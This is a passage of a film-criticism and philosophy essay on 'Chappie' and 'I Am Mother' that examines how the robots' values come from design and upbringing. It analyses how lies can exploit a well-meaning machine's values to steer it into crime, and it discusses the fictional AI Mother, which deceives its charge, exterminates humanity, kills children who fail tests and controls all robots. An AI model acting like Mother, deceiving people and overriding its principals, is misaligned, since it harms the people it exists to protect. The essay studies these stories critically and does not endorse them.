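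None of this makes Chappie tougher. After the young men attack him, he sits alone on a hill and pats a stray dog that comes up to him. Back at the hideout, Yolandi shouts at Ninja for what he did to Chappie, whom she sees as a child. Ninja apologises and tries a different approach. He teaches Chappie martial arts, how to handle weapons, and how to walk and talk like a gangster, and he decorates him with jewellery and spray paint. Chappie loves it and readily copies Ninja's slang. He tells people not to laugh because he is being cool, but he still refuses to shoot anyone.

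Arriola-Mendoza, Maldonado-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Parenthood of Artificial Children in Fiction Films*, classify these three ways of bringing up a robot and compare Chappie's carers with the couple who adopt a robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). They chose three sequences from each film, listed the characters' costumes, props and important lines, and interpreted them using developmental psychology. Their concepts include attachment, the bond between a child and its carer, and parenting style, which depends mainly on how much a parent demands and how much warmth the parent gives. A securely attached child seeks comfort from its carer and feels safe enough in the carer's presence to explore.

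Arriola-Mendoza and colleagues conclude that Chappie is securely attached to Yolandi, whose parenting style they call authoritative, meaning that she is warm but sets limits. He is anxious with Ninja because he wants his approval and fears harm. Ninja's style is authoritarian, since he demands obedience and shows little affection. Deon is encouraging but bad at setting boundaries.

These labels suit the characters, but the paper has little evidence for them. Its close analysis covers only about eight minutes around Chappie's activation, and a psychologist would hesitate to call a baby securely attached to a woman he had just met. Yolandi doesn't set many limits either. The classification also leaves out honesty. Strict, lenient and cold parents can all tell the truth, but Ninja gets what he wants from Chappie mainly by lying to him.

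### How Ninja gets round a promise

Ninja needs Chappie to rob a van, but Chappie has promised not to commit crimes. Ninja frightened him by leaving him with strangers and won his admiration by training him, but neither made him willing to break his promise. Ninja's lies persuade him almost immediately.

The gang first needs money for explosives, so Ninja and Amerika get Chappie to steal cars. Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis from the University of South Africa, says that Chappie believes the cars belong to Ninja. In du Plooy's account, the gang tells him that the drivers are bad people who need punishing. The two accounts are compatible, since Chappie would think anyone who had stolen Ninja's car was a bad person. He doesn't mean to steal, because he thinks he is getting his father's property back.

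Ninja and Amerika next lie to Chappie about weapons. Since he won't use a gun, they tell him to use knives, claiming that knives don't hurt people but only make them go "sleepy weepy". He believes them, and is horrified when he cuts someone during the robbery and sees that the person is frightened and in pain.

Ninja tells Chappie that Deon made him to die and that money from the robbery will buy him a new body. Chappie is dying, and Deon did put him in a body with a battery that nobody can replace. But Deon didn't want him to die, and Ninja doesn't intend to buy him a body. The lie gives Chappie a reason to join the robbery and turns him against Deon, the one person who would have told him not to. In Movie Mistakes' *Quotes from Sharlto Copley movies and TV shows*, Deon answers the charge with "I built you to live", but by then Chappie has reason to doubt him because Deon hadn't told him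 about the battery.

We can tell whether Ninja has corrupted Chappie's values or only his beliefs by asking what Chappie would have done if he had known the truth. He would presumably have left the cars alone. He learns the truth about the knives in the middle of the robbery and is appalled. If Ninja had taught him to enjoy hurting people, or not to care, the sight of blood would not have upset him.

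Chappie's decision to join the robbery because his battery is dying is harder to excuse. He knows that the robbery is a crime and that he has promised not to commit any, but he agrees because he doesn't want to die. If Ninja had been telling the truth about the new body, Chappie would still have broken his promise. Dorfling says he goes against his own moral compass to survive. That is a real choice, though most people would judge it leniently, as they would a starving man who steals food. The lies about the knives matter here too, because they led Chappie to think he could save his life without hurting anyone.

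Du Plooy quotes Gary Marcus, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that Chappie "doesn't just learn a set of facts" but also a set of values. Marcus is right, but most of the harm in the car thefts and the robbery comes from false things Chappie has learned.

Ninja's method of lying would work on any machine that means well and relies on its user to tell it what is going on. A liar can use the machine's existing values instead of trying to give it bad ones, which takes time and may fail. A rule against hurting people offers little protection if the machine relies on the user to tell it what hurts them. If the machine is loyal or has a sense of justice, the user can falsely claim to have been robbed and ask it to put things right. Good values even help the liar in one respect, by making it easier to predict which lies will get the machine to act.

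The remedy is for the machine to check what people tell it, and Chappie's failure to do so is hard to believe. By the time of the robbery, he has used the internet to work out how to move a mind from one body to another, so he could have looked up knives in a fraction of a second. This is probably just careless writing, but it is not absurd behavior for a child. Children look up things they are curious about, and Chappie has no reason to be curious about something his father, Ninja, has already explained. He believes Ninja because he loves him, whereas Turing's imaginary pupil believes its teacher because its builder has stored a sentence telling it to.

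When Chappie discovers that Ninja has lied to him, he comes to distrust Deon as well. Dorfling quotes him asking, "Why do you humans do this? Why do you all lie?" The car thefts may also have had an effect that learning the truth doesn't undo, because they gave Chappie practice in punishing people he thought were bad.

### When he knows the truth

After the robbery, Chappie learns that he was never going to get a new body, and he prepares to kill Ninja. Ninja really has betrayed him, so this time Chappie can't be excused for acting on a false belief. Deon then arrives to warn them that Tetravaal wants to destroy Chappie, so we never find out whether Chappie would have killed Ninja.

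Vincent attacks the hideout with MOOSE, the heavy combat robot he built and controls remotely through a helmet. Hippo has come to collect his money, and he and Amerika die in the fighting. Yolandi dies saving Ninja, and Deon is badly wounded. Chappie blows up MOOSE and drives Deon to the factory, where he finds Vincent.

Chappie punches and kicks Vincent, breaks his arm and throws him against the ceiling. During the beating, he lectures Vincent against guns and violence, calls him a very bad man, and says he is going to teach him a lesson (du Plooy transcribes part of the scene). Vincent is unconscious by the time Chappie says, "Now, I forgive you, bad man." Dorfling writes that Chappie kills him, but in other accounts of the film, Vincent is left barely alive.

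Chappie is right about the facts here too. Vincent did kill Chappie's mother, and he cut off Chappie's arm a few days earlier. What Chappie was taught to value explains the beating. Ninja taught him to fight and told him that he had to fight to survive. Chappie probably also learned from Ninja that one teaches bad people a lesson by hurting them, since that was the gang's story about the drivers. Deon forbade him to use guns. Chappie obeys that rule literally, but he still breaks Vincent's bones.

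The rage itself more likely comes from Deon's program. Nobody teaches Chappie to be angry about a death, and if he can love Yolandi, he can presumably hate whoever kills her. Blomkamp seems to have thought along these lines. In *Sci-fi film Chappie examines the power of humanity*, Leung reports Blomkamp's idea that human beings would be less violent without consciousness. If that is right, Deon could not have given Chappie a mind capable of affection without some risk of rage like this.

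Du Plooy interprets the beating as the moment when Chappie becomes fully human, with human faults. She points out that he forgives only after taking revenge, and that he preaches non-violence while being violent. She also thinks that viewers enjoy the scene because they side with the robot against the man. If so, the scene is uncomfortable, because the audience is approving of what Ninja taught him.

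In The Iron Giant, the Giant stops attacking the army when Hogarth turns out to be alive and tells him to stop. Chappie stops beating Vincent, who is at his mercy, even though Yolandi is dead and nobody tells him to stop. This is better evidence of restraint than the Giant gives, although the Giant never beats a helpless man.

Chappie's next decision is the best evidence of his values in the film. His battery has almost run out, and he has a machine that can move a mind into a new body, but he uses it on Deon first. Before the robbery, he wanted to live so much that he broke a promise, but now he risks his life for the man he had blamed for building him to die. Deon, in his new robot body, then moves Chappie's mind into another Scout just in time.

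### Scouts and MOOSE

The ordinary Scouts have the same kind of body as Chappie but not his mind. In Dorfling's comparison, the Scouts stand like soldiers, speak in a uniform voice and obey whoever is in charge. Chappie crawls around the floor when he wakes up, and later struts like Ninja. When Blomkamp shows Chappie's view, words the robot has learned appear at the edge of the picture, while a Scout's view is much less personal.

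Chappie differs from the other Scouts in both his program, which Deon wrote, and his upbringing, so comparing them cannot show how much either contributed to the difference. The comparison does show that the body contributes little. The end of the film confirms this, since Chappie and Deon both move into new Scouts and remain recognisably themselves.

The Scouts have no values of their own, and they cut crime only as long as the police control them. Vincent needs only the guard key to shut them all down, and criminals then take over the streets. In an interview that Dorfling quotes, Blomkamp said he expected police robots like the Scouts within about a decade, and that they worried him more than "real AI". His film gives some grounds for this worry. Ninja had to deceive Chappie to get him to commit a robbery, but anyone who controlled the Scouts could have ordered them to commit one.

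Vincent is proud that MOOSE has no mind. He tells a television reporter that its operator is a "thinking, adaptable, humane, moral human being," meaning himself. He calls Chappie a godless freak, and he prays before he puts on the helmet to attack the hideout. During the attack, MOOSE acts vindictively because Vincent, a vindictive man, is controlling it.

This is a fair point against Vincent, since human control of a weapon only helps if the human is decent. But it doesn't show that a robot with its own mind is safer, because Blomkamp chose to make the human a sadist and the robot a sweet-natured child. If MOOSE had had a kind operator and Chappie had spent his five days alone with Ninja, the same film could have supported Vincent's side.

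### Was the slate blank?

Szollosy thinks that Blomkamp starts from the idea of the blank slate and believes that people learn violence rather than being born with it. But if Chappie were a blank slate, he would have to learn kindness too, and Blomkamp seems to think that Chappie has some goodness from the start. In another interview, which Dorfling quotes, Blomkamp says that the film is about "the birth of a pure soul or spirit".

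Other writers also find good tendencies in Chappie from the start. Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence* calls him "innocent and intrinsically honest". Christianity Today says he has both good and evil in him. Dorfling thinks the film strongly favours nurture, and that Deon's influence explains Chappie's reluctance to rob the van while Ninja's explains his decision to do it. But even in Dorfling's account, Chappie fights for survival by instinct and comes to care about others naturally.

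Chappie may be gentle with the dog on the hill because he imitates everyone, and Yolandi has already comforted him when he was frightened. His gentleness could also be innate, since no one has told him to be kind to animals and he has just had good reason to be bitter. His horror at the knife wound is similarly ambiguous, because Deon has already taught him that hurting people is wrong.

Chappie's fear when he wakes up and his wish to go on living are certainly innate. They aren't moral tendencies, but they help explain what happens to him, because a robot that didn't mind dying would have had no reason to accept Ninja's offer. His need for affection also seems to be built in, since within minutes he goes to the person who is gentlest with him. That need helps him learn from Yolandi, but it also makes him easier for Ninja to fool.

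Deon apparently did not build in any rule against violence. Du Plooy mentions Asimov's Laws, and Chappie's refusal to harm people does resemble the First Law. But Asimov's engineers built the Laws into the robot's brain, whereas Deon has to ask Chappie for a promise. Chappie can also break that promise, as he does when he attacks Vincent.

Most plausibly, Deon built a mind that feels fear, gets attached to people and is probably upset by seeing them in pain, then left its teachers to supply the rules. This resembles Pinker's view that human sympathy is innate but by default extends only to one's own group. Chappie is tender towards his family, but after Vincent attacks them, Chappie tells him that he has hurt "my peoples" and is merciless to him for a few minutes.

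Chappie is kind partly because his director wanted him to be, but the discussion so far treats him as if he had a program we could examine. In another passage that Dorfling quotes, Blomkamp told an interviewer that Hollywood robots always blow us up and that he had decided to "go the other way". He also gave Chappie square eyes instead of a single beam of light to make him look softer. Apart from robots with minds copied from adults, the film never shows a second robot running Deon's program. To learn what Deon built in, we would need to see another robot with that program grow up without him or Yolandi.

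### A muddle or a fable?

Most critics disliked *Chappie*. InDaily's *Chappie falls into a droid void* (2015) criticizes the film for coming close to the moral challenges of its time without quite addressing any of them. Seth Fletcher, writing for Scientific American, wanted to know whether the film presented artificial intelligence as something to welcome or fear. He enjoyed himself but found only "the seeds of a nature-versus-nurture argument". On a generous reading, he says, robots become whatever we make them, so Ninja makes Chappie a criminal and Deon pulls him back. But the film also seems to suggest that human beings are rotten and Chappie is better than they are, which Fletcher thinks undercuts the argument.

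If the film's theme is that an innocent creature is the product of its environment, a robot who lives for five days with armed robbers ought to turn out worse than Chappie does. One can reply that his environment also includes Deon and Yolandi, and that they do him more good than Ninja does him harm. This reply saves the theme, but the theme then explains very little, because almost any result would fit it. If Chappie had become a murderer, one could have attributed that to Ninja's influence.

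Blomkamp has two answers to his critics. He told Den of Geek that the film is about what it means to be sentient, not about AI, and that he chose a robot because it was an easy way to ask whether another kind of consciousness matters as much as ours. In Dazed's *Neill Blomkamp's futurist fixation*, he said that while making the film he had come to doubt whether such AI was possible. If it did arrive, he thought, it would spread across the world's computers and look nothing like Chappie. He also said that he deliberately mixed slapstick with serious questions, which reviewers took for a loss of control, because he wanted to present the deepest subject there is as a "farcical giant joke". He admitted that his directing might have kept some of the film's ideas from coming across.

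Du Plooy defends him at length in a close reading of the film that draws on the philosopher Donna Haraway's idea of kinship between beings who are not related by blood. She argues that the human characters are flat on purpose, so that viewers will care about a machine and wonder why people treat one another worse. This explains well why Chappie is so much more appealing than anyone else in the film. It is less convincing as a defence of the other characters, because a director could explain any badly written character as irony and we would have no way to tell the difference.

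Szollosy offers a simpler defence, that the film works well as a fable about human violence and need not teach us about robots, just as Aesop need not teach us about foxes. Even Corliss (2015), whose *Chappie Movie Review* in *Time* is unfavourable, calls it a "violent parenting parable". If the film is a parable, we can forgive the implausible file, consciousness.dat, with which Deon brings Chappie to life. But Szollosy also objects that Chappie's birth is so miraculous that he can only be a symbol, and that the symbolism amounts to the "rather prosaic point" that violence begets violence.

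It is a little unfair to treat Chappie as a fable about violence begetting violence. Chappie does not respond to violence with much violence until someone kills his mother. After the young men set fire to him, he pats a dog. He robs a van because his father lies to him. As a fable about parents and children, the film is neither prosaic nor muddled.

Some viewers understood it this way. Dorfling ran an online survey about *Chappie* and used the 55 complete replies, along with 57 about *I, Robot* (2004), in which robots try to take over. One respondent wrote that everything Chappie thought or did was taught, so AI will be good if we teach it to be. Another pointed out that Chappie helps to commit crimes because he doesn't know any better, but also protects the people he cares about. We can't tell from two comments what the other respondents thought, but neither writer seems to have found the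 film confusing.

The figures are less flattering to the view that a lovable robot makes people feel better about real ones:

| | *Chappie* | *I, Robot* |
|---|---|---|
| Cared about at least one robot | 76% | 86% |
| Thought the film showed its robots in a positive light | 69% | 39% |
| Felt more positive about future AI afterwards | 15% | 9% |
| Felt less positive about future AI afterwards | 36% | 53% |

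More than twice as many survey respondents said they felt worse about AI after *Chappie* as said they felt better, even though most of them liked the robot. Dorfling suggests, based on their comments, that his innocence reminded them how easily people could misuse such a machine. If so, the deceit affected them more than his sweetness did. But the survey asked people how the film had changed their feelings, which is less reliable than asking about their feelings before and after. The respondents to the *Chappie* survey were also 91 per cent men, and Dorfling classed 85 per cent of them as likely to be optimistic about technology to begin with.

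The fable stops working at the end, when the film turns from raising a child to escaping death. Before the robbery, Chappie had tested his mind-copying machine on Yolandi, and Ninja finds the copy among her things after her funeral. Chappie takes over Tetravaal's factory by remote control, builds a robot with her face and loads her mind into it. The film's last shot shows her new eyes opening. Du Plooy wonders whether he does this for her sake or because he is lonely. She also points out that Yolandi was a violent criminal as well as a loving mother, and that the copy will be both. Nobody asked Yolandi whether she wanted to come back, so Chappie decides for her, as Deon decided for him.

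## I Am Mother: a machine that raises a child

In *I Am Mother* (2019), a robot raises a girl she has grown from a frozen embryo in an underground bunker. The robot, Mother, calls the girl Daughter and teaches her ballet, surgery and moral philosophy. As far as the girl knows, everyone else is dead.

The film was the first feature by the Australian director Grant Sputore, who had previously made commercials. In *Interview with I AM MOTHER Director Grant Sputore*, he told Lines that he and the screenwriter, Michael Lloyd Green, outlined the story in about three days and then spent a year on four or five drafts. In 2016 the screenplay appeared on the Black List, a list of film executives' favourite unproduced scripts, and Sputore thinks this persuaded Hilary Swank to take it seriously.

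Sputore and Green knew nobody at Wētā Workshop, which had built Chappie's robots, but they emailed the company and it agreed to make Mother. According to the Duke Chronicle (2019), Luke Hawker helped develop the robot suit and wore it during filming, while Rose Byrne supplied the voice. The toddlers in the cast had to get used to the suit before they could act with it. Sputore says the relationship they formed with the robot was real.

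### The story in two orders

The finished film closely follows Green's shooting script, *I Am Mother* (2017). In the script, Daughter at first believes Mother's claims that wars killed everyone, that the land outside is contaminated, and that the embryos in the vault are brothers and sisters who will be born once Mother has learned how to raise a good child. When Daughter is nearly 17, a mouse chews through a cable and cuts off the power. She catches it and shows it to Mother, hoping it means the surface is safe. Mother incinerates it in case it carries disease.

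Soon afterwards a wounded woman, played by Swank and never named, hammers on the outer door. Daughter hears her, lets her in and hides her from Mother. The Woman takes off her gas mask and comes to no harm, so the contamination was a lie. She says robots just like Mother have been killing people. Mother admits she lied, but says she is a different kind of machine from the ones outside, and that people designed the bunker as a fail-safe in case humanity died out.

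Mother then tells Daughter that the bullet from the Woman's hip matches the Woman's own gun, which means another human shot her. Daughter breaks into Mother's cabinet, compares the bullets and sees that they don't match. In the same cabinet she finds the file of an earlier daughter who failed a test at age seven. She searches the incinerator and pulls out a child's jawbone.

The Woman has told Daughter about other survivors, who live in mines. She holds a blade to Daughter's throat to make Mother open the door, and the two escape. But the Woman fled the mines years ago, when the starving people there turned on one another, and has lived alone in a shipping container ever since. Daughter goes back for her newborn brother, past a platoon of armed robots. Mother tells her that the robots are all Mother, a single mind with many bodies, and that this mind wiped out humanity to raise better people.

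Daughter asks to raise the embryos herself. Mother gives in and guides the gun in Daughter's hand to the part of her own chest that holds her processor, and Daughter fires. That night another robot, speaking in Mother's voice, finds the Woman in her container and shuts the doors.

In chronological order, the story begins when people build an artificial intelligence whose purpose, according to the plot synopsis on IMDb, is to protect humanity. It decides that humans are going to destroy themselves, and its robots kill nearly all of them. While explosions are still shaking the bunker, one of the robots gets up from its dock and begins to grow a baby. Over the next four decades, the same AI rocks children to sleep in the bunker and hunts adults on the surface. It kills at least one of the children. Towards the end of that period, it plants corn and young trees and puts up machines that seem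 to clean the air.

An attentive viewer can work some of this out from the captions in the finished film before Daughter does. The opening scene takes place one day after the extinction, and the next caption gives the day as 13,867. Looper points out in *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* that this is almost 38 years later, yet Daughter is plainly a teenager. About 21 years are missing, so the baby in the opening scene is someone else. In *I Am Mother*, an episode of their film podcast, Nelson and Wright realise that the little girls who seem to grow into Daughter are different children. In Green's script, the second girl died at seven. If Mother raised them one at a time, the first could have lived to about 14, but nobody in the film explains what happened to her.

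### The doctor's five patients

Mother teaches morals through set books and hard cases. In one lesson, a doctor has five patients who each need a different organ to survive. A sixth patient arrives with a deadly but curable condition, and his organs would suit all five. The doctor can treat him and let the others die, or let him die and give them his organs. *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix's I Am Mother* (Travis, 2019) quotes the lesson from the finished film, which matches the script nearly word for word. Philosophers usually discuss a harsher case, in which a surgeon kills a healthy visitor for his organs. Mother's doctor only has to withhold a treatment, which many people find easier to excuse.

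Daughter, who has not finished the reading, guesses that the doctor should do nothing. Mother reminds her of the "fundamental axiom" of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. Mother then changes the case so that Daughter is the doctor and the only match for the five patients, and asks whether Daughter should die for them.

Daughter replies that it depends on who they are, because they might be murderers or thieves who would go on to hurt more people. Mother asks whether she doesn't feel that every human has intrinsic value and an equal right to life. Daughter says she did last month, when Mother was teaching Kant.

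This is a fair criticism of the course, since Daughter has apparently learned to agree with whichever philosopher she is reading. Her doubt about the five patients is also much closer to Mother's real principle than Mother admits. In class, Mother says everyone has an equal right to life, but she has already killed most of humanity for not being good enough.

Travis concludes that Mother acts on Bentham's principle while Daughter sympathises with Kant's. In *I Am Mother*, a review for the *Journal of Religion & Film*, Ramji (2019) writes that Mother uses Kant's ethics to decide to destroy humanity. Travis's reading is more convincing, because Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and killing billions of people to make room for better ones clearly breaks this rule.

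But Mother doesn't get Bentham quite right either. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he wrote that the measure of right and wrong is "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". Mother tells Daughter to minimise the pain of the greatest number. Green may have meant nothing by the change, but it matters because death ends pain and also makes happiness impossible. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Mother is not quite Smart's ruler, since she causes a great deal of pain and wants there to be people afterwards, but her version of the axiom would still be a better excuse for the extinction than Bentham's.

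When a real patient turns up, Daughter ignores her own argument. She knows nothing about the Woman, who is carrying a gun and might well be a murderer or a thief, but she lets her in anyway. Later, when the Woman won't let Mother operate on her, Daughter does it instead. Daughter says she did what anyone would.

Daughter may have learned this kindness from Mother's care, if not from her lessons on Bentham. She has also spent many evenings watching old recordings of Johnny Carson's talk show, in which people are nearly always pleasant to one another, and she tries to shake the Woman's hand because Carson shakes hands with his guests. Sputore told Lines that a talk show would fascinate a girl who had never met anyone. In the back story he and Green imagined, she had started with the most recent talk shows and worked backwards. Carson doesn't look after Daughter, so his influence is part of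 what Turing called "other experience".

Daughter also learns to hide things. The death of the mouse gives her a good reason to conceal the Woman. When Mother is about to inspect the airlock, Daughter distracts her by falsely confessing that she found a second mouse and let it go outside, and Mother thanks her for her honesty.

Daughter then sits the exam Mother gives her every year. In the script it begins with questions about thawing embryos and the growth of a foetus. Daughter marks statements such as "I often feel misunderstood" as true or false. A camera records her reactions as she watches pictures of families, animals and war flash up with loaded words. She rows on a machine with a mask over her face, and Mother weighs her and takes a swab from her mouth. She scores 93 per cent, her best result yet. Mother praises her character and lets her choose the next embryo as a reward.

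Just before these tests, Daughter lied to Mother. She said the Woman had hardly told her anything, when the Woman had asked Daughter to run away with her. Either the exam cannot detect this lie, or Mother doesn't mark her down for it.

Mother tells Daughter that the exam tests Mother's own competence more than Daughter's. An earlier girl scored 58 per cent, and her file ends with the words "project aborted". If the exam was really a test of Mother, the low score was Mother's failure, but she killed the girl for it.

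### Teaching or sorting?

To get the daughter she wants, Mother raises each girl patiently, with what looks like affection, and kills any who fail. She gives all the credit to upbringing, telling Daughter that she is superior to the Woman "because I raised you to be". Daughter's success does not show that upbringing alone was responsible, because Mother also selected her.

If Mother's teaching made no difference and each girl had a one-in-three chance of passing, the chance of three failures in a row would be (2/3)³, or 8/27. The chance that at least one girl passed would be 19/27, or about 70 per cent. So even if her lessons were worthless, Mother would probably raise a daughter who passed by the third attempt. The bunker holds 63,000 embryos, and with only ten attempts the chance would be 98 per cent.

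Even a well-behaved child may have only a one in three chance of passing every exam, because she takes one each year. If she has a 90 per cent chance of passing each exam, and the results are independent, her chance of passing all ten between the ages of seven and sixteen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

The order of the results tells us a little more. If the first girl also failed, which the film doesn't settle, we can compare three accounts of Mother's teaching:

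| Each girl's chance of passing | At least one pass in three | Two failures, then a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, because the teaching makes no difference | 19/27 (70%) | 4/27 (15%) |
| 2/3, because the teaching was good from the start | 26/27 (96%) | 2/27 (7%) |
| 1/3 for the first two and 2/3 for the third, because Mother improved | 23/27 (85%) | 8/27 (30%) |

A teacher who was good from the start is the most likely to succeed by the third attempt, but she is unlikely to fail twice first. Mother's actual record of two failures followed by a success is twice as probable if the teaching makes no difference, and twice as probable again if she improved. Mother gives this last explanation herself when she tells the little girl who asks about the embryos that mothers need time to learn. Looper notes that she gets better at jokes and tries new cake recipes. But a factor of two is weak evidence,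 and anyone can think of an explanation that fits three results after seeing them.

To find out whether her lessons work, Mother would have to vary them. For example, she could raise some girls without teaching them moral philosophy and compare the two groups' average scores, including the failures. As it is, each girl comes from a different embryo and Mother is more experienced each time, so nobody can tell whether the third girl did better because of her genes, Mother's experience or luck.

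Selection also wastes lives, which is easy to miss if we look only at the children who pass. At a pass rate of one in three, Mother kills two children on average for each one she keeps. Raising all 63,000 embryos this way would produce about 21,000 adults and 42,000 dead children. Ramji admires the moral education in the film, but ends by asking how many children Mother raised and killed to get one she considered worthy. We would need that number to judge both the education and the killing.

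### Who raised Mother?

Mother tells Daughter that she made her the woman she is. No character can say who shaped Mother, and the film never shows anyone raising her. She already knows how to deliver a baby when she first leaves her dock.

She does learn some things from experience. She already wants to comfort the baby, but she has to learn how. When the baby won't stop crying, she tries pop, reggae, rock, jazz and hip hop before she finds that an old children's song works.

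That wish presumably comes from her design. She tells the Woman that her primary directive is to care for humanity, and in IMDb's synopsis she tells Daughter at the end that she was created to protect it. Mother is a practised liar, and she makes the first statement while trying to get the frightened Woman to accept an injection. But the two statements agree, and she has little left to hide when she makes the second.

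Caring for humanity can mean caring for every living person or caring for the species. The builders probably wanted both and didn't expect them to conflict. Mother cares for the species and treats any particular person, whether a stranger in a mine or a seven-year-old girl, as replaceable.

Nelson and Wright compare Mother to the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and eventually uses human beings as raw material. On this reading, Mother does what people asked, and they should have asked more carefully. The comparison is only partly right. The paperclip machine's goal has nothing to do with people, whereas Mother's whole task is about them, and she kills them because of a prediction. She tells Daughter that the failure of the species was inevitable, but she may be wrong. If she only wanted to protect humanity, she would have had no reason to attack if someone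 had convinced her that it would survive.

The builders may have given Mother decent values but far too much confidence in her own judgment. Over dinner, Daughter asks what would happen if Mother's measurements of the contamination were wrong. Mother asks in reply whether Daughter has ever known her to be mistaken. Daughter hasn't, but she has never been able to check.

Another of Mother's remarks is harder to trace to a directive. After telling Daughter that humanity was bound to fail, she adds that eventually she would have been alone. TV Tropes' *I Am Mother* page takes loneliness to be her motive. A machine built to care for people might well mind having nobody to care for, so her loneliness could be a side effect of her design. She could also have become attached to people by working with them, in which case she had something like an upbringing. She must have existed for some time before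 the extinction, but the film doesn't show that period. She tells Daughter that she doesn't remember living anywhere except the bunker, but this can hardly be true of a mind that was directing robots all over the world on the day the bunker opened.

The film implies that Mother's concern for humanity was built in, but leaves open how she came to interpret it as she did. Her builders might have written the interpretation into her, failed to rule it out, or taught it to her by the way they behaved. The answer also matters for the children, because Daughter will raise them with values she got partly from Mother. A mistake by Mother's builders could therefore affect everyone born from now on.

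### Was the rebellion part of the plan?

Sputore told Lines that the ending is not particularly ambiguous. He described Daughter as a girl who at first believes what she hears and does as she is told, but who comes to decide for herself what is right and wrong, "completely independent of everyone around her".

The Woman's last scene makes this harder to accept. The robot in the container tells her it is curious that she has survived when others haven't. In the script, it adds that someone might have been watching out for her until now. Nelson and Wright recall the robot in the finished film talking about someone having a purpose for her. Looper concludes that the Woman's visit was part of Daughter's exam, and that Daughter is only carrying out Mother's plan when she shoots Mother and takes over.

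Looper also suggests that the Woman was one of the first children from the bunker, and that a couple of survivors found and raised her. Her age fits, since Travis puts her in her late thirties, and a baby born just after the extinction would now be almost 38. If this is right, Mother wanted a daughter who would help a stranger, check what she was told and come back for a baby, and Mother arranged a test of all three.

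But some of Mother's actions don't fit such a thorough plan. She locks Daughter in the laboratory and then digs her thumb into the Woman's wound to make her say where the mines are. If Mother had been guiding the Woman's life for decades, she should have known where they were. She cannot be staging this for Daughter, who is too far away to see it. She also hides a tracking device in the Woman's bag, which she wouldn't need if she already knew where the Woman lived. When Daughter asks to take over, Mother first puts her off until "someday", then says that this is not what she wanted for them.

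A looser plan fits the film better. Mother may have spared the Woman, or driven her towards the bunker, to see what Daughter would do, and then improvised. She didn't need to foresee every step, because she controlled all the robots outside and could have stopped Daughter whenever she liked.

On either version, Mother shaped Daughter and set up the situation in which Daughter rebelled. Philosophers have a standard argument about whether someone in Daughter's position is responsible for what she does.

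### Professor Plum and Daughter

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom set out the argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). It consists of four stories in which a man called Professor Plum kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. In all of them he is sane, he could respond to good reasons for acting differently, and he endorses his desire to kill in the way that Frankfurt requires. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

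- Neuroscientists created Plum and control him from moment to moment with something like a radio, which produces the reasoning that leads him to kill.
- Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which makes the killing inevitable in his circumstances. They do nothing afterwards.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist, with the same result.
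- Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that the radio-controlled Plum is not to blame. He then argues that it makes no difference whether the neuroscientists interfere all the time or only at the beginning, whether neuroscientists or parents do the shaping, or whether anybody does it on purpose. The best explanation of Plum's innocence is that causes beyond his control determine what he does. The same is true of the ordinary man, so he isn't to blame either. If everything is determined, nobody deserves blame or praise simply for what they have done.

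Daughter most resembles the Plum in Pereboom's argument whose family trained him. She had no say in who raised her and no other company, and Mother intended her to turn out a certain way. The argument applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If it works and Mother's training determined what Daughter would do, Daughter deserves no praise for going back for her brother. Pereboom can still say that going back was good and that she is suited to looking after a baby.

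Michael McKenna replied in "A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument" (2008). What he calls a soft-line reply looks for a difference between the stories that affects Plum's responsibility. He advises against relying on this, because Pereboom can usually rewrite the story to remove the difference. McKenna's own hard-line reply accepts that all four men are in the same position, and starts from the ordinary man.

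The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary man in a determined world is responsible for his actions, so Pereboom can't begin by assuming that he isn't. If that question is open, and none of the differences between the stories matters, then it is also open whether the man with the radio is responsible. McKenna claims only that the stories don't prove Plum innocent, not that he has proved Plum guilty. He also warns that talk of neuroscientists makes us picture a puppet, although Plum is supposed to have as full a mental life as anyone else.

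Pereboom answered that someone who is really undecided about the ordinary man should be willing to learn from the clearer case of the man with the radio. The dispute therefore depends largely on which case one trusts more.

We could treat Daughter as McKenna treats Plum by starting with an ordinary girl whose strict but loving mother teaches her at home. Before trusting the girl with her baby brother, the mother leaves her alone with a neighbour in trouble to see what she will do. Most people would give the girl some credit for helping. Now suppose the mother is a robot and has planned the test for years. The girl still thinks the same way and cares about the same things, so it isn't obvious that she loses the credit.

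Mother's lies seem a better reason to doubt Daughter's independence. Ninja got Chappie to steal by lying to him, and most of us would blame Ninja for the thefts. But Daughter uncovers some of Mother's lies by comparing the bullets and looking in the incinerator. By the time she asks to take over the bunker, she knows about the dead girl, the extinction and the robots, and she still wants to raise the children. She doesn't know that Mother may have sent the Woman, and she probably wouldn't have left her brother behind if she had known.

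Selection makes Daughter's case different from any of Plum's. If the lessons made no difference and Daughter was simply the girl who passed, Mother only made sure that a girl with such a character would be the one left alive. She did not produce that character, so she would be wrong to say that she had made Daughter who she is. Daughter still wouldn't have earned her character, because she didn't choose her embryo either. Pereboom thinks that luck of this kind gives people no more responsibility than determinism does.

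McKenna's reply is consistent with Sputore's view that Daughter becomes her own person, but it doesn't imply that she is independent of everyone around her. Mother still controls every robot on the planet, so Daughter can raise the children as she thinks best only as long as Mother approves of the results.

### A good mother?

Ramji comes closest to defending Mother. She reads the film as a contest between religion and ethics that ethics wins. The Woman prays and has crosses in her container, but she deceives Daughter and tells her it is no sin to look out for yourself. Daughter, brought up on ethics alone, goes back for her brother and becomes the perfect mother. But two people are too few to judge religion by, and these two had very different lives. The Woman lived among starving people in a mine and Daughter lived in a warm bunker full of food, and Mother was responsible for both situations.

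Travis admires the film's respect for the unborn. She points out that when Daughter asks whether her brothers and sisters are in the storage units, Mother offers to let her meet them, and that Mother later asks her to choose "the next member of our family". Mother is less respectful once the children are born, and in Green's script she treats a girl who fails her exam as a project rather than as family.

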